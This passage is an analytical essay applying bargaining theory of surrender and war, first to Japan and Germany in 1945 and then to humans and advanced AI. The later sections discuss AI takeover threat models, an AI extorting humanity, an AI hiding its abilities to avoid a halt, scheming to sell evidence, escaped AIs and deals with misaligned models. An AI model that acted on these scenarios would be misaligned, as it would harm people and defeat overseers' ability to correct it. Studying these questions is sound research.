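In its cable the next day, Japan asked for more than Togo's condition. It accepted the declaration provided that this did not prejudice the emperor's prerogatives "as a Sovereign Ruler", which Frank reads as letting the emperor veto an occupation's reforms. Secretary of State James Byrnes replied that the authority of the emperor and the government would be subject to the Allied commander. He thus refused the veto but implied that there would still be an emperor. On 14 August the emperor overruled the ministers who found this reply unacceptable.

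Kecskemeti treats the case as evidence that a winner is more inclined to make political concessions when the loser can still resist strongly. Advice from Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, supports this. In a memorandum of 2 July, he recommended offering terms because a landing would probably commit Japan to last-ditch resistance. But some officials wanted to keep the emperor for other reasons. According to History News Network's *Unconditional Surrender*, conservatives saw him as a figurehead who could help stabilise a defeated Japan, while New Dealers saw the monarchy as a bastion of reaction. The emperor's authority also proved useful immediately, as Japanese commanders in China and the southern area at first announced that they would not obey the order to surrender, and it took several days to secure their compliance.

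A loser therefore does best to ask for terms that matter much more to it than to the winner. In the 100-point example, S will give up at most 30 points, by its own valuation, to avoid a fight. If W values keeping its throne at 40 points and S loses only 5 points by allowing it, W can get more than 30 points by W's valuation.

Kecskemeti also believed that a better surrender policy might have ended the war much earlier. Frank's evidence casts doubt on this. In an exchange that the Americans read in July, Japan's ambassador in Moscow advised Togo that the best terms available were unconditional surrender with the Imperial House preserved, and Togo rejected even that. But Togo was answering his own ambassador, and might have found a formal American offer harder to refuse.

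Historians still argue about what changed in August. Frank adds the leaders' fear of revolt at home to the usual explanations, the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack. Shoji emphasises that the emperor had stopped believing in Ketsu Go. His aides had inspected the beaches near Tokyo where a landing was likely and found most of the defences unfinished, contrary to what the army had told him. The emperor's estimate of Japan's residual capacity was falling while the American estimate was rising, which made agreement easier. A W that privately knows it can do only 15 points of damage should be glad to settle with an S that fears 30.

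Ketsu Go also had a basic weakness, because it could work only if the Americans invaded. Leaders of the US Navy preferred blockade and bombardment, and Frank remarks that under that strategy Japan's commanders would have had nothing to offer but national suicide. Residual capacity counts in bargaining only if S can't avoid the damage by choosing another way to win.

### Germany's refusal to stop

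Germany fought on until Berlin fell. Hitler recognised only victory or destruction, and in March 1945 he ordered his own side to destroy everything of value on German territory. The Allies could hardly have persuaded him to make peace by offering to spare something he wanted to preserve. The Americans refused every German request for a partial surrender.

The German surrender was the only truly unconditional one among Kecskemeti's four cases. Even so, Admiral Karl Dönitz's caretaker government, formed after Hitler's death, gained something by stalling. Its forces kept fighting the Soviets while surrendering readily to the British and Americans, and between 2.5 and 3 million soldiers and civilians escaped the Soviet advance. They escaped before the final surrender, so this gain didn't depend on anyone's promise.

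### The price of surrendering late

W's residual capacity falls as the fight goes on, because S won't concede anything to avoid damage it has already suffered. If S believes that W will fight to the end, W can stop at any point and demand as much as S would still lose if the fight continued.

| How much of the fight is over | Damage W can still do | What W has lost so far | Best total for W |
|---|---|---|---|
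| None | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| A quarter | 22.5 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Half | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Three quarters | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| All | 0 | 10 | −10 |

S ends up with 70 points in every row, so W bears the whole loss from the delay, including the damage to S. If W waits until three quarters of the fight is over, it does no better than if it had yielded at the start in return for nothing.

S may also be able to reduce W's capacity without fighting. Suppose S would lose 5 points by waiting a month, but could find and remove half of W's explosives in that time. It would then face at most 15 points of damage and could be sure of 80. W can therefore get at most 20 points today, even though it could still do 30 points of damage.

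An early surrender isn't always better, though. If S thinks W can do only 10 points of damage, W can get at most 10. By fighting until it has inflicted 5 points, W loses about 1.7 points but may convince S that it can inflict another 25. Japan's army hoped for something like this, and the fighting on Okinawa did make the Americans more cautious. Fighting first works only if W can still do enough damage afterwards.

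W's capacity can also collapse suddenly if its soldiers surrender on their own initiative. Lehmann and Zhukov (2017) point out that troops who surrender make conquest easier for the enemy, and that a government can hardly deter anyone if its troops won't fight. For this reason, many governments treat surrender as treason. W's leaders therefore have to bargain while their troops are still willing to fight.

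Nakao (2019), in *Moving Forward vs. Inflicting Costs in a Random-Walk Model of War*, analyses when a losing side surrenders. Two equally matched sides fight over a row of forts, and each battle either moves the front by one fort or leaves it in place. In one example, each side starts with six forts, has a one-in-four chance of winning any battle, and loses 1 point per period of fighting. Winning the war is worth 200 points. If neither side could surrender, the war would last 72 periods on average. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side surrenders after losing five forts, which cuts the average to 50.

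Nakao then lets a side spend a period punishing its opponent instead of trying to take a fort. If the punishment takes more than about 3.1 points from the opponent, an opponent that has lost four forts surrenders at once instead of waiting to lose a fifth. The punishment must take more than 5.5 points to make a side surrender after losing only three forts. A side that is far enough ahead therefore switches from advancing to punishing, and harsher punishments tend to end the war sooner.

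Nakao sees this pattern in the Pacific War, where the United States turned to blockade, firebombing and atomic bombs once its victory was only a matter of time. He warns, however, that punishment may accompany victory simply because the winning side is the one that uses it. The losers in his account can't negotiate terms and surrender early to escape further losses, whereas W also does so because it can still get something in return.

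### What happens after the loser disarms

Suppose W surrenders early enough to get 20 points and hands over its explosives. S can now take the 20 points without losing anything. S may have made the promise sincerely, but it no longer has its reason to keep it.

Whether W should still surrender depends on what it would suffer if S broke the terms. Suppose S would then take back the 20 points and carry out reprisals that leave W 25 points worse off. W would lose 10 points by fighting on, so it should accept the terms only if it thinks the chance that S will keep them is more than one in three. If W thinks the chance is one in four, it fights, even though S would get 80 points from a settlement and only 70 from a fight.

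Offering more doesn't help S much. If S raises the offer to 30, W still surrenders only if it thinks S is at least 27 percent likely to keep its word, and an S that plans to cheat can promise 30 as easily as 20. But if W would lose less than 10 points to reprisals, an ordinary W surrenders even if it expects S to cheat.

Fearon counted commitment problems like this one among the main causes of rational war, and Powell showed that several other explanations reduce to commitment problems. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) describe the usual version. A state that is weak today will soon be strong, and its opponent could profitably attack it now. To prevent this, the rising state must compensate the opponent for waiting. If it can't concede enough today, it must promise the rest for later, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is strong. The opponent therefore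 attacks while it can.

In a surrender, the agreement itself causes the shift in power. W prefers to fight on if what it can collect before disarming, plus what it expects to keep afterwards, is worth less than resisting. Suppose a vengeful W would gain 5 points by resisting. If S can hand over only 3 points that it can't take back, and W doesn't trust S's promise of the rest, they fight, although both would prefer to settle for 20 and 80.

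Giving up territory can have the same effect as giving up weapons. Fearon (1997), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, considers disputes over things like territory that can make the side that gains them militarily stronger. If W gives up a mountain pass, the rest of its country may be harder to defend.

A loser that surrenders on terms is safest when the winner would want to do what it promised even if it had never made the promise. Japan had to disarm with no firmer guarantee than Byrnes's wording. The emperor and the prime minister, Suzuki Kantaro, said they believed the Americans had good intentions. They had some evidence in a telegram from Japan's minister in Sweden, which described news reports that Washington had overcome Soviet and other opposition to keeping the imperial system. Italy was also a precedent, since according to American Heritage the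 Allies had let it keep its king and government in 1943. Most importantly, the Americans expected to govern more easily through the emperor than without him.

### Ways to hold the winner to its terms

W can keep some of its means of resistance. If it keeps 20 points of the good and enough explosives to do more than 20 points of damage, S expects to lose by breaking the terms, provided it believes W would use the explosives. Many wars end with both sides still armed. Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67 ended short of total military victory.

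But S wanted an end to resistance, and a W that keeps its explosives can resume resisting. Toft, in *Ending Civil Wars*, reports Robert Wagner's claim that this makes negotiated settlements less stable than victories. The weapons W keeps can also provoke the attack they are meant to prevent. Baliga and Sjostrom, writing on the causes of war, note that a state that wants only security may attack because it fears its opponent will strike first.

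W could instead disarm in stages. Suppose S owes W 20 points, payable in gold that W can send abroad. If W gives up all its explosives first, S can keep the whole 20. If they make the exchange in twenty steps, S can keep only 1 point by cheating, and W keeps its remaining explosives. The last step is still a problem because W has nothing further to withhold, and if both sides reason backward from there, the earlier steps may fail too. But a penalty of just over 1 point is now enough to deter cheating, rather than one of more than 20.

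This works for payments that S can't take back, but not for a promise to leave W with its harbour, because S can seize the harbour as soon as W has given up the last of its explosives. W would have to keep some explosives for as long as it wanted the harbour, much as an aggressor must stay armed to go on collecting tribute.

An outside guarantor could punish S for breaking the terms. If S would gain 20 points by breaking them, it will be deterred only if it expects to lose more than 20 points as punishment. If S sees only an even chance that the guarantor will act, the guarantor must be able to take more than 40 points from it. A guarantor strong enough to do this may still be unwilling to fight over somebody else's surrender. Punishing S is easier if S has deposited something valuable with the guarantor beforehand, because the guarantor can simply keep it.

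S can also give up the means of breaking its word, for example by withdrawing its army across a river and destroying the bridges. A return can remain possible, as long as S would lose more by it than the 20 points it would gain. W must be able to see that S has no other way across, and S must be willing to do without those forces against other enemies.

### Peace that depends on a threat

Leventoğlu and Slantchev point out that if states fight because they can't trust each other's promises, it isn't clear how fighting could lead to a settlement, since the promises seem no more reliable afterwards. They answer with a model in which peace holds only if each side can credibly threaten to impose large enough costs on an opponent that breaks it.

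In the model, two states dispute a prize and have resources of their own. In each period they negotiate, and then both decide at the same time whether to fight. Every battle uses up resources and may make one side collapse, and the survivor then takes everything. A state that attacks while the other keeps the peace runs no risk of collapse in that battle. A settlement must therefore be worth at least as much to each side as a surprise attack.

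In their example, each state starts with 30 points and the prize is worth 12. A battle costs each side 1 point and has an 18 percent chance of making one of them collapse. If both states survive twelve battles, they make peace.

They don't stop one battle earlier because each would still gain by attacking. Suppose they have fought eleven battles and have 50 points left between them, so an equal settlement would give each 25. A surprise attack has an 18 percent chance of winning the 48 points that would remain after the battle. If it fails, both know that they will settle in the next period for 24 each, so attacking is worth about 28.3 points (0.18 × 48 + 0.82 × 24). No settlement can hold, because 50 points aren't enough to give both sides that much.

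After the twelfth battle, an equal settlement gives each side 24 points. If a surprise attack failed at this point, the two sides would fight six more battles before peace became possible again. That risk makes an attack worth slightly less than 24 points, so they can settle.

Each state ends up with less than the 30 points it began with, and would have done better to concede the prize at the start. The chance that both survive all twelve battles is also only about 9 percent. From the sixth period on, they could make peace immediately if each believed that the other would answer an attack by fighting to the end. Neither believes this, because both would want to stop at the next opportunity. Attacking is less risky when peace is likely to follow soon, and this makes peace harder to reach.

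These states are equally strong, so the figures don't carry over to a W that is certain to lose. But the result explains why disarming W is so dangerous to the terms W has won, because S then has nothing to fear from breaking them. It also shows how destruction can help make peace. As the two sides use up their resources, a surprise attack would gain less, so a weaker threat is enough to deter it.

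### Promising restraint before becoming much stronger

A winner's promise can matter even before a war. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what would happen if other countries expected powerful AI to give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every field indefinitely. They use "trampling" to mean the United States using this advantage to threaten another country's survival. They aren't sure that such an advantage is technically possible. But a rival that feared it might start a preventive war while it still could, because its capacity to do harm may soon be worth nothing, like that of a party running out of explosives.

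Patell and Guest identify two main difficulties the United States would face in promising restraint convincingly. The gains from breaking the promise might be enormous, so a penalty that looks severe today could seem trivial later. The country's intentions might also change, because new people take office or power changes the people already there. A sincere promise today is therefore weak evidence of what the United States would do with the advantage.

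Spending money to show good faith doesn't help much. An aggressive state would be willing to spend as much as a restrained one, because it hopes to dominate its rivals later and so gains even more from avoiding a preventive war. Public promises are better in principle, since breaking them damages a government's reputation. But American voters might not punish leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be strong enough to punish them.

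The United States could try to make trampling impossible by building AI systems that lack the necessary abilities or refuse to use them for trampling. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to verify that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States. Even a system with no dangerous abilities might help scientists invent new weapons, and it would have to pass its restrictions on to any successor it helped build. Patell and Guest warn that a method for making AI systems' behaviour permanent could just as well preserve bad principles, and would make mistakes harder to correct.

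They also discuss deposits that a guarantor might hold. If the United States got its deposit back on a fixed date, it could attack the next day. They suggest depositing AI chips in a country that the United States has little control over. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, so the deposit could last indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. The United States might try to recover the chips by force, but it would have to do so at the same moment it attacked its rival. The deposit would also have to be large enough to matter to a country that powerful AI had made far richer.

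More ordinary measures include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave, and giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. Patell and Guest doubt any of these would be enough alone, but think several together might be. They consider deposits, and weapons that can fire only in response to aggression, much more speculative and far outside what the United States would accept today.

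The United States can more easily convince rivals that it will show enough restraint if they are unsure it will gain the advantage. Suppose a rival would lose 100 points if the United States gained the advantage and used it against the rival, and 20 points by fighting a war that was sure to prevent this. If the rival is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, it holds back only if it thinks the chance that the United States would use it is below 20 percent. If the rival sees only a one-in-four chance that the United States will gain the advantage, it holds back as long as it thinks the chance that the United States would then use it is below 80 percent. Rivals may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise has to last only until they do.

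## Bargaining between humans and more capable AI systems

A future AI system may be misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with human ones, and strong enough to defeat humanity. Humanity would then be the weaker party, and the question is whether the AI would rather settle than fight. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, proposed giving AI systems legal freedoms so that they could pursue their goals openly and have less reason to deceive people or rebel. In the discussion published with it, Barnett defended the idea with Fearon's theory of war, arguing that different goals don't cause wars by themselves, because even two sides with nothing in common lose by fighting and can gain by trading.

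Barnett's example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to make paperclips. If it stole or cheated, people might deactivate it, and it would make no paperclips. If the law let it own property, it could do better by buying and making them openly. Barnett expects much stronger systems to leave people alone too. As humans lose influence, they become easier to harm, but an AI also gains less by harming them, much as few people today have reason to attack hunter-gatherers. An AI could still harm people without wishing to, as people kill wild animals by clearing forests. Barnett replies that humans, unlike animals, can negotiate and make agreements.

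### How much a settlement could give humanity

Even if the AI prefers to settle, humans can get at most what the AI would lose by defeating them, just as W can get at most 30 points. That may be less than humans need to survive.

By one estimate, people would need over 5 percent of the world's land even if they all lived as densely as Bangladeshis do, at about 1,300 per square kilometre. This is roughly right, since 8.3 billion people at that density would take up about 6.4 million square kilometres, which is 4.3 percent of all land or about 6 percent of habitable land. Bangladesh also grows most of its own rice within its borders, but its land is unusually fertile and most of its people are poor. Farming now uses about 34 percent of the world's land. Humanity's needs therefore lie somewhere between about 4 percent, for a meagre life on the best soil, and more than a third, for present diets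 and methods. If the good in the 100-point example were the world's land, the 30 points that W can get would cover the lower figure but not the higher one.

The share of the AI's resources that humans need would be far smaller if the AI spread into space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches the Earth, so an AI that could collect the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving the Earth its sunlight. But humans would need the largest share while the AI's resources are still mostly on Earth, which is also when giving up that share would set the AI back most, because leaving land and energy to people may slow its expansion.

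To obtain that share by threats, they would have to be able to destroy something the AI values at least as much. An AI that is sure to win has presumably spread too widely for people to switch it off, so even nuclear weapons might not do enough damage. The AI might also be able to kill people using few resources, while leaving power stations and factories intact. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, point out that a conflict that harms humans may not harm the AI systems involved. One reason, given in *AGI and War*, is that human labour now produces most of what is valuable, so a conqueror who kills people destroys much of what he might have gained. An AI that could do the work itself would lose much less.

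A commenter on *Consider granting AIs freedom* objected that a negotiated solution may be extortion. An AI that would profit from a pandemic could offer not to start one in exchange for a large payment, and another AI could make the same demand five minutes later. The terms would get worse for humans as they became less able to resist and had less to offer. Eventually, an AI might offer people a painless death if they didn't resist. This would count as a successful bargain because both sides would still prefer it to a fight.

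Barnett answered that such extortion would not leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI systems would create so much new wealth. Even in less than ideal cases, Barnett expected humans to secure something like a comfortable retirement. The bargaining model implies only that a settlement is better than fighting, not that it is better than life before AI.

### AI systems that might lose a war

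In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AI systems with about as much power as humanity. He leaves out far stronger systems because the losses from fighting shrink as the difference in power grows, which gives the stronger side little reason to bargain. In his model, war destroys a fraction d of the disputed resources, so a side with probability p of winning expects to get p(1 − d) of them by fighting.

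The two sides may disagree about their chances of winning a war. Suppose war would destroy 20 percent of the resources, the AI thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, and humans think they have a 60 percent chance. The AI then wants at least 64 percent of the resources and humans want at least 48 percent, so no division satisfies both. With these losses, a settlement is possible only if the two estimates add up to no more than 125 percent.

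Goldstein thinks humans and AIs are especially likely to disagree about who would win a war between them. No such war has taken place, and a score on a test of an AI's abilities doesn't translate into a chance of victory. Weapons that work against people, such as biological ones, may do nothing to software. People who think of AI only as an obedient tool may also be certain that they would win. They would then demand at least 80 percent of the resources, and an AI that thought it had more than a one in four chance of winning would rather fight.

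Commitment is the other difficulty. AI systems will probably keep getting stronger, so humans can't rely on an AI to keep today's terms later, for the same reason that a loser can't rely on a winner's promise. Goldstein expects the shift in power to be fast and possibly sudden, because developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear abruptly, and AI systems may improve themselves. Sudden shifts are worse because the declining side has less time to adjust the terms. The most obvious things to bargain over also affect who would win a later war, since accepting an off-switch makes an AI weaker and being allowed to improve itself makes it stronger.

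A war might also be hard to limit. Enemies often rely on what Schelling called focal points, conspicuous stopping places such as a river or the line between nuclear and other weapons. Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Both get 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If they choose differently, the side that chose total war gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. A side should therefore choose limited war only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. In wars between humans, each side often has reason to expect restraint because both have cities and civilians that the other could attack. An AI may have neither, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

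Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 suggestion of publishing "price lists" for military actions. Each human city might be paired with a group of computers, which people would destroy if AI systems destroyed the city. Territory would provide a clear boundary, but it would also give the AI a base, so it might cause the shift in power that Goldstein fears. Limits on growth are easier to defend on his account because they directly reduce the commitment problem, although an AI that wanted to improve itself would have a reason to resist them.

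### When a far stronger AI would take only part

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers an AI far more capable than any human, the case Goldstein leaves out. The AI places no value on human welfare but wants something people produce, such as zinc for making paperclips in Thompson's example. Thompson then weakens the human position step by step.

| Position of humans | What the AI does | What this requires |
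|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | It trades | They would lose less by punishing theft than by tolerating it |
| They can't punish it but can move to a rival AI | It takes a moderate amount | The AI is patient |
| They can neither punish it nor leave | It taxes them | The AI is patient |
| It has only one opportunity to take from them | It pays in advance | The AI is willing to wait for delivery |

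The second and third cases depend on the same calculation. Suppose the AI gets 100 points by taking everything now and 10 in each later year, because people who have lost everything produce little. A moderate tax would bring it 40 points every year. It prefers the tax if a point next year is worth at least two thirds of a point now. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

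In the last case, people produce only enough to survive, so that there is almost nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. Suppose buying zinc is worth 10 points to the AI at delivery, and leaving people alone is worth 6 points now. The AI pays in advance if it values a point at delivery at 0.6 points or more now. Otherwise, it leaves people alone.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if humans can't credibly punish the AI, they have nowhere to go, and the AI cares little about the future. But some of the other outcomes are also terrible. Thompson accepts that an AI with a lasting interest in human output might enslave people, and argues that it would at least feed and care for them if this made them more productive.

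The conclusion also depends on what humans make remaining valuable to the AI. Suppose the AI could earn 50 points a year by using humans' land and energy itself. Taking everything would then bring 100 points now and 50 a year afterwards, compared with 40 a year from the tax, so the AI would take everything however patient it was. Thompson argues that even an AI better than people at making zinc might leave the work to them and use its own computing power for something more valuable. But the AI would have good reason to employ people only if their work was worth more to it than the resources that keep them alive.

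### When the AI no longer needs humans

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) analyses what happens as that need disappears. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. Mohseni compares a settlement with what humans had before AI, the standard Barnett used to answer the charge of extortion. If bargaining fails, people may lose some of what they had, so they may accept a peaceful agreement that leaves them worse off than if the AI had never existed.

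In the model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and AI technology makes each unit more productive in human hands. If it makes resources ten times as productive, people need only a tenth of them to live as well as before. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them that much only if

share humans need < share of output the AI would lose without their help + share of output they could destroy.

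If the AI could produce only half as much without people, they can get the tenth they need through trade alone. If it could produce 95 percent as much, they must also be able to destroy more than 5 percent of its potential output. If it doesn't need them at all, they must be able to destroy more than 10 percent. This last case is W's position. (When the AI still needs people, Mohseni also requires that their share be large enough to keep them working.)

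As an AI becomes more capable, the human threat weakens, even if humans lose none of their weapons. If humans could destroy 20 units of output, that would be 20 percent of the output of an AI able to produce 100 units, but only 2 percent for one able to produce 1,000. The condition also shows only that an acceptable agreement exists. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give people just enough to keep them working or negotiating, and this might be less than they had before AI.

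Once people can neither help nor hurt the AI enough, they stay as well off as before only if it cares about them. Mohseni gives the AI a payoff that is a weighted average of its own goal and human welfare. If it needs nobody and people can do it no damage, the weight on human welfare must exceed

κx ÷ (κx + b),

where κ is what the AI could achieve with all the resources, x is the share people need and b is their welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the model. If x is one tenth, the weight must be above 61 percent when κ is 10, 94 percent when κ is 100, and 99 percent when κ is 1,000.

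The exact percentages depend on the units of the two payoffs. The minimum rises towards 100 percent whatever the units, but only if the AI always has a valuable use for more resources. An AI with a limited goal wouldn't need to care about people as much. Nor would an AI if human technology improved as fast as it did, because people would then need a smaller share. If that share, x, falls tenfold each time κ rises tenfold, the minimum stays at 61 percent. Mohseni also agrees with Barnett that an AI that can get everything it wants without touching what humans have will leave them no worse off.

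Even if some AI systems care about people, competition could favor those that don't. Suppose caring systems leave a tenth of their resources to people, uncaring ones leave nothing, and systems multiply in proportion to what they keep. The uncaring systems spread unless penalties take at least a tenth of their resources on average. If each penalty takes half of a system's resources, monitors have to catch at least one uncaring system in five. If the monitors are AI systems too, this protection weakens as more of them stop caring about people.

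Thompson and Mohseni reach different conclusions mainly because Thompson assumes that the AI keeps wanting human output and Mohseni assumes that it eventually won't. They don't contradict each other about what a given AI would do. Mohseni's assumption seems safer for planning, because people who prepare for an AI that doesn't need them lose little if it turns out that it does.

Mohseni also finds that if the AI can buy what it needs from several groups of people, they will undercut each other, so only a group or coalition that controls something irreplaceable keeps any leverage. Another of Mohseni's results is that if people would halt development if they learned how capable an AI had become, a capable AI has a reason to hide its abilities, even if it is well aligned. This makes Goldstein's first remedy, better measurement, harder to carry out.

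### Deterring an AI outside human control

Defence researchers Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) doubt that threats would work against a powerful uncontrolled AI. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they argue that deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh losses and change its behaviour to avoid punishment, and that such an AI is unlikely to share those incentives. Once it could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power and energy, sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might have little effect on it.

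The argument that people can't deter a more capable AI combines two claims, that the AI wouldn't respond to losses and that people couldn't inflict any. The first is doubtful for an AI that plans. Thompson points out that an AI with any goal will look for the most efficient way to reach it, so it will take a credible penalty into account. Generous and colleagues themselves describe the AI as self-preserving, which implies that it has something to lose. The exceptions are systems with nothing to lose after they act, such as one that only wants to finish a task today and doesn't care whether people delete it tomorrow.

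The second claim depends on what people can still deny the AI. An AI that runs in hundreds of data centres loses little if people shut one down. It may lose a great deal if they control the factories that make its replacement chips, at least until it can build its own, so deterrence is most likely to work early.

Even then, the AI will comply only if it expects to do better by doing so. If people would otherwise delete any escaped AI they found, they need to offer it something it wants and make the offer believable.

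### Deals with AI systems that are unlikely to win

Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes proposals to offer deals to AI systems. Here the AI is the weaker party, capable enough to attempt a takeover but unable to be sure of succeeding. The philosopher Will MacAskill has suggested that such a system might prefer a deal. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that an AI with no cooperative way to get what it wants is left with only uncooperative ones.

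Suppose a takeover is worth 100 points to an AI, a failed attempt is worth nothing, and the AI has a one in ten chance of succeeding. It should accept any deal worth more than 10 points. If it thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that people will keep their promise, they have to promise more than 25. How much people would have to give up depends on what the AI wants. For an AI that wants as many resources as possible, 10 points might be a tenth of everything humanity will ever have, which no company can promise. An AI with modest wants might get most of what it wants from a small payment.

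In a deal with humans, an AI might provide evidence of its own misalignment, report other systems or stop hiding its abilities. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says that the AI doesn't have to be conscious as long as it acts as if it can make deals. It is less clear which AI the deal would be with, because a developer talks to one running copy of a model, and that copy's agreement may not bind the others.

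The main obstacle is that AI systems have good reason to distrust the people making the offer. Developers often place AI systems in simulated situations without telling them, and have an especially strong incentive to trick a misaligned system into revealing itself. Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have proposed that developers adopt formal honesty policies. Developers would mark real situations and genuine offers with a credible tag, and would compensate a system they had deceived for a safety test. But if developers stopped lying to AI systems altogether, they would have to give up many of their current training and testing methods.

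A developer that expects to deal with many AI systems also has a reason to keep its promises, because later systems may learn how it treated earlier ones. This helps only if the later systems can trust the record of that treatment. The developer chooses what its models read in training, so a model may suspect that a history of kept promises is part of a test.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads work on model welfare at the AI company Anthropic, tested a deal with the model Claude 3 Opus. They let it object to tasks it didn't want to do, and in some cases offered up to $4,000 for causes it chose. Claude accepted the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and they paid the $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than letting it take its objection to Fish did. The experiment shows that a model can respond to an offer, but not that payment persuades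 it. It also gives little evidence about how a system with a serious chance of taking power would respond.

Rewards could also encourage the behaviour they are meant to expose. If developers pay $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI might scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. Confessing may also be a bad bargain for the AI. Salib notes that an AI that reveals its misalignment gives its developers a reason to modify it or keep it out of use. Once it has confessed, it has nothing left to withhold, like a garrison that has given up its explosives. Developers could pay first, or let an independent party hold the payment, but the AI would still need some assurance about what the developers would do to it afterwards.

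Legal rights might make promises to AI systems easier to enforce. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts, for the sake of human safety rather than AI welfare. Each trade would then give both sides a reason to expect another. When a reader asked whether capable AI systems would soon own everything, the reply was that this depends on whether humans keep an advantage in producing some goods. Mohseni notes that Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which may need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Rights and deals are therefore more promising for systems that could still lose a conflict with humans, and they may need to begin before anyone can tell how long that will remain true.

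### Threatening to sabotage a rival state's AI

States might also threaten each other's AI projects. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage its project, with cyberattacks at first and attacks on data centres if necessary. No state would try to dominate the others because it would expect this response.

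This threat is easier to believe than W's threat to resist, because a state that is falling behind gains by carrying it out, unless its rival's retaliation would be worse than being dominated. But the state has to act in time. Suppose success is worth 100 points to the leading state, and sabotage would leave it 30 points worse off than if it had not tried. The threat deters the leading state only if the chance of successful sabotage is above 77 percent. A state that could hide its project, or spread it over many sites, might well go ahead.

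Another weakness, according to Generous and colleagues, is that nobody knows where states' red lines on AI lie. A lead of a few months might give one state a large advantage, so its rivals might strike early, and it is unclear how far an attack on data centres would escalate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to build AI that matches the best humans at every mental task. They think carefully designed deterrence might be one alternative to racing, but put more weight on international cooperation. They also question whether the winner of such a race could dominate the losers completely. If it couldn't, states would have less to fear from losing and less reason to risk war by sabotaging the leader.
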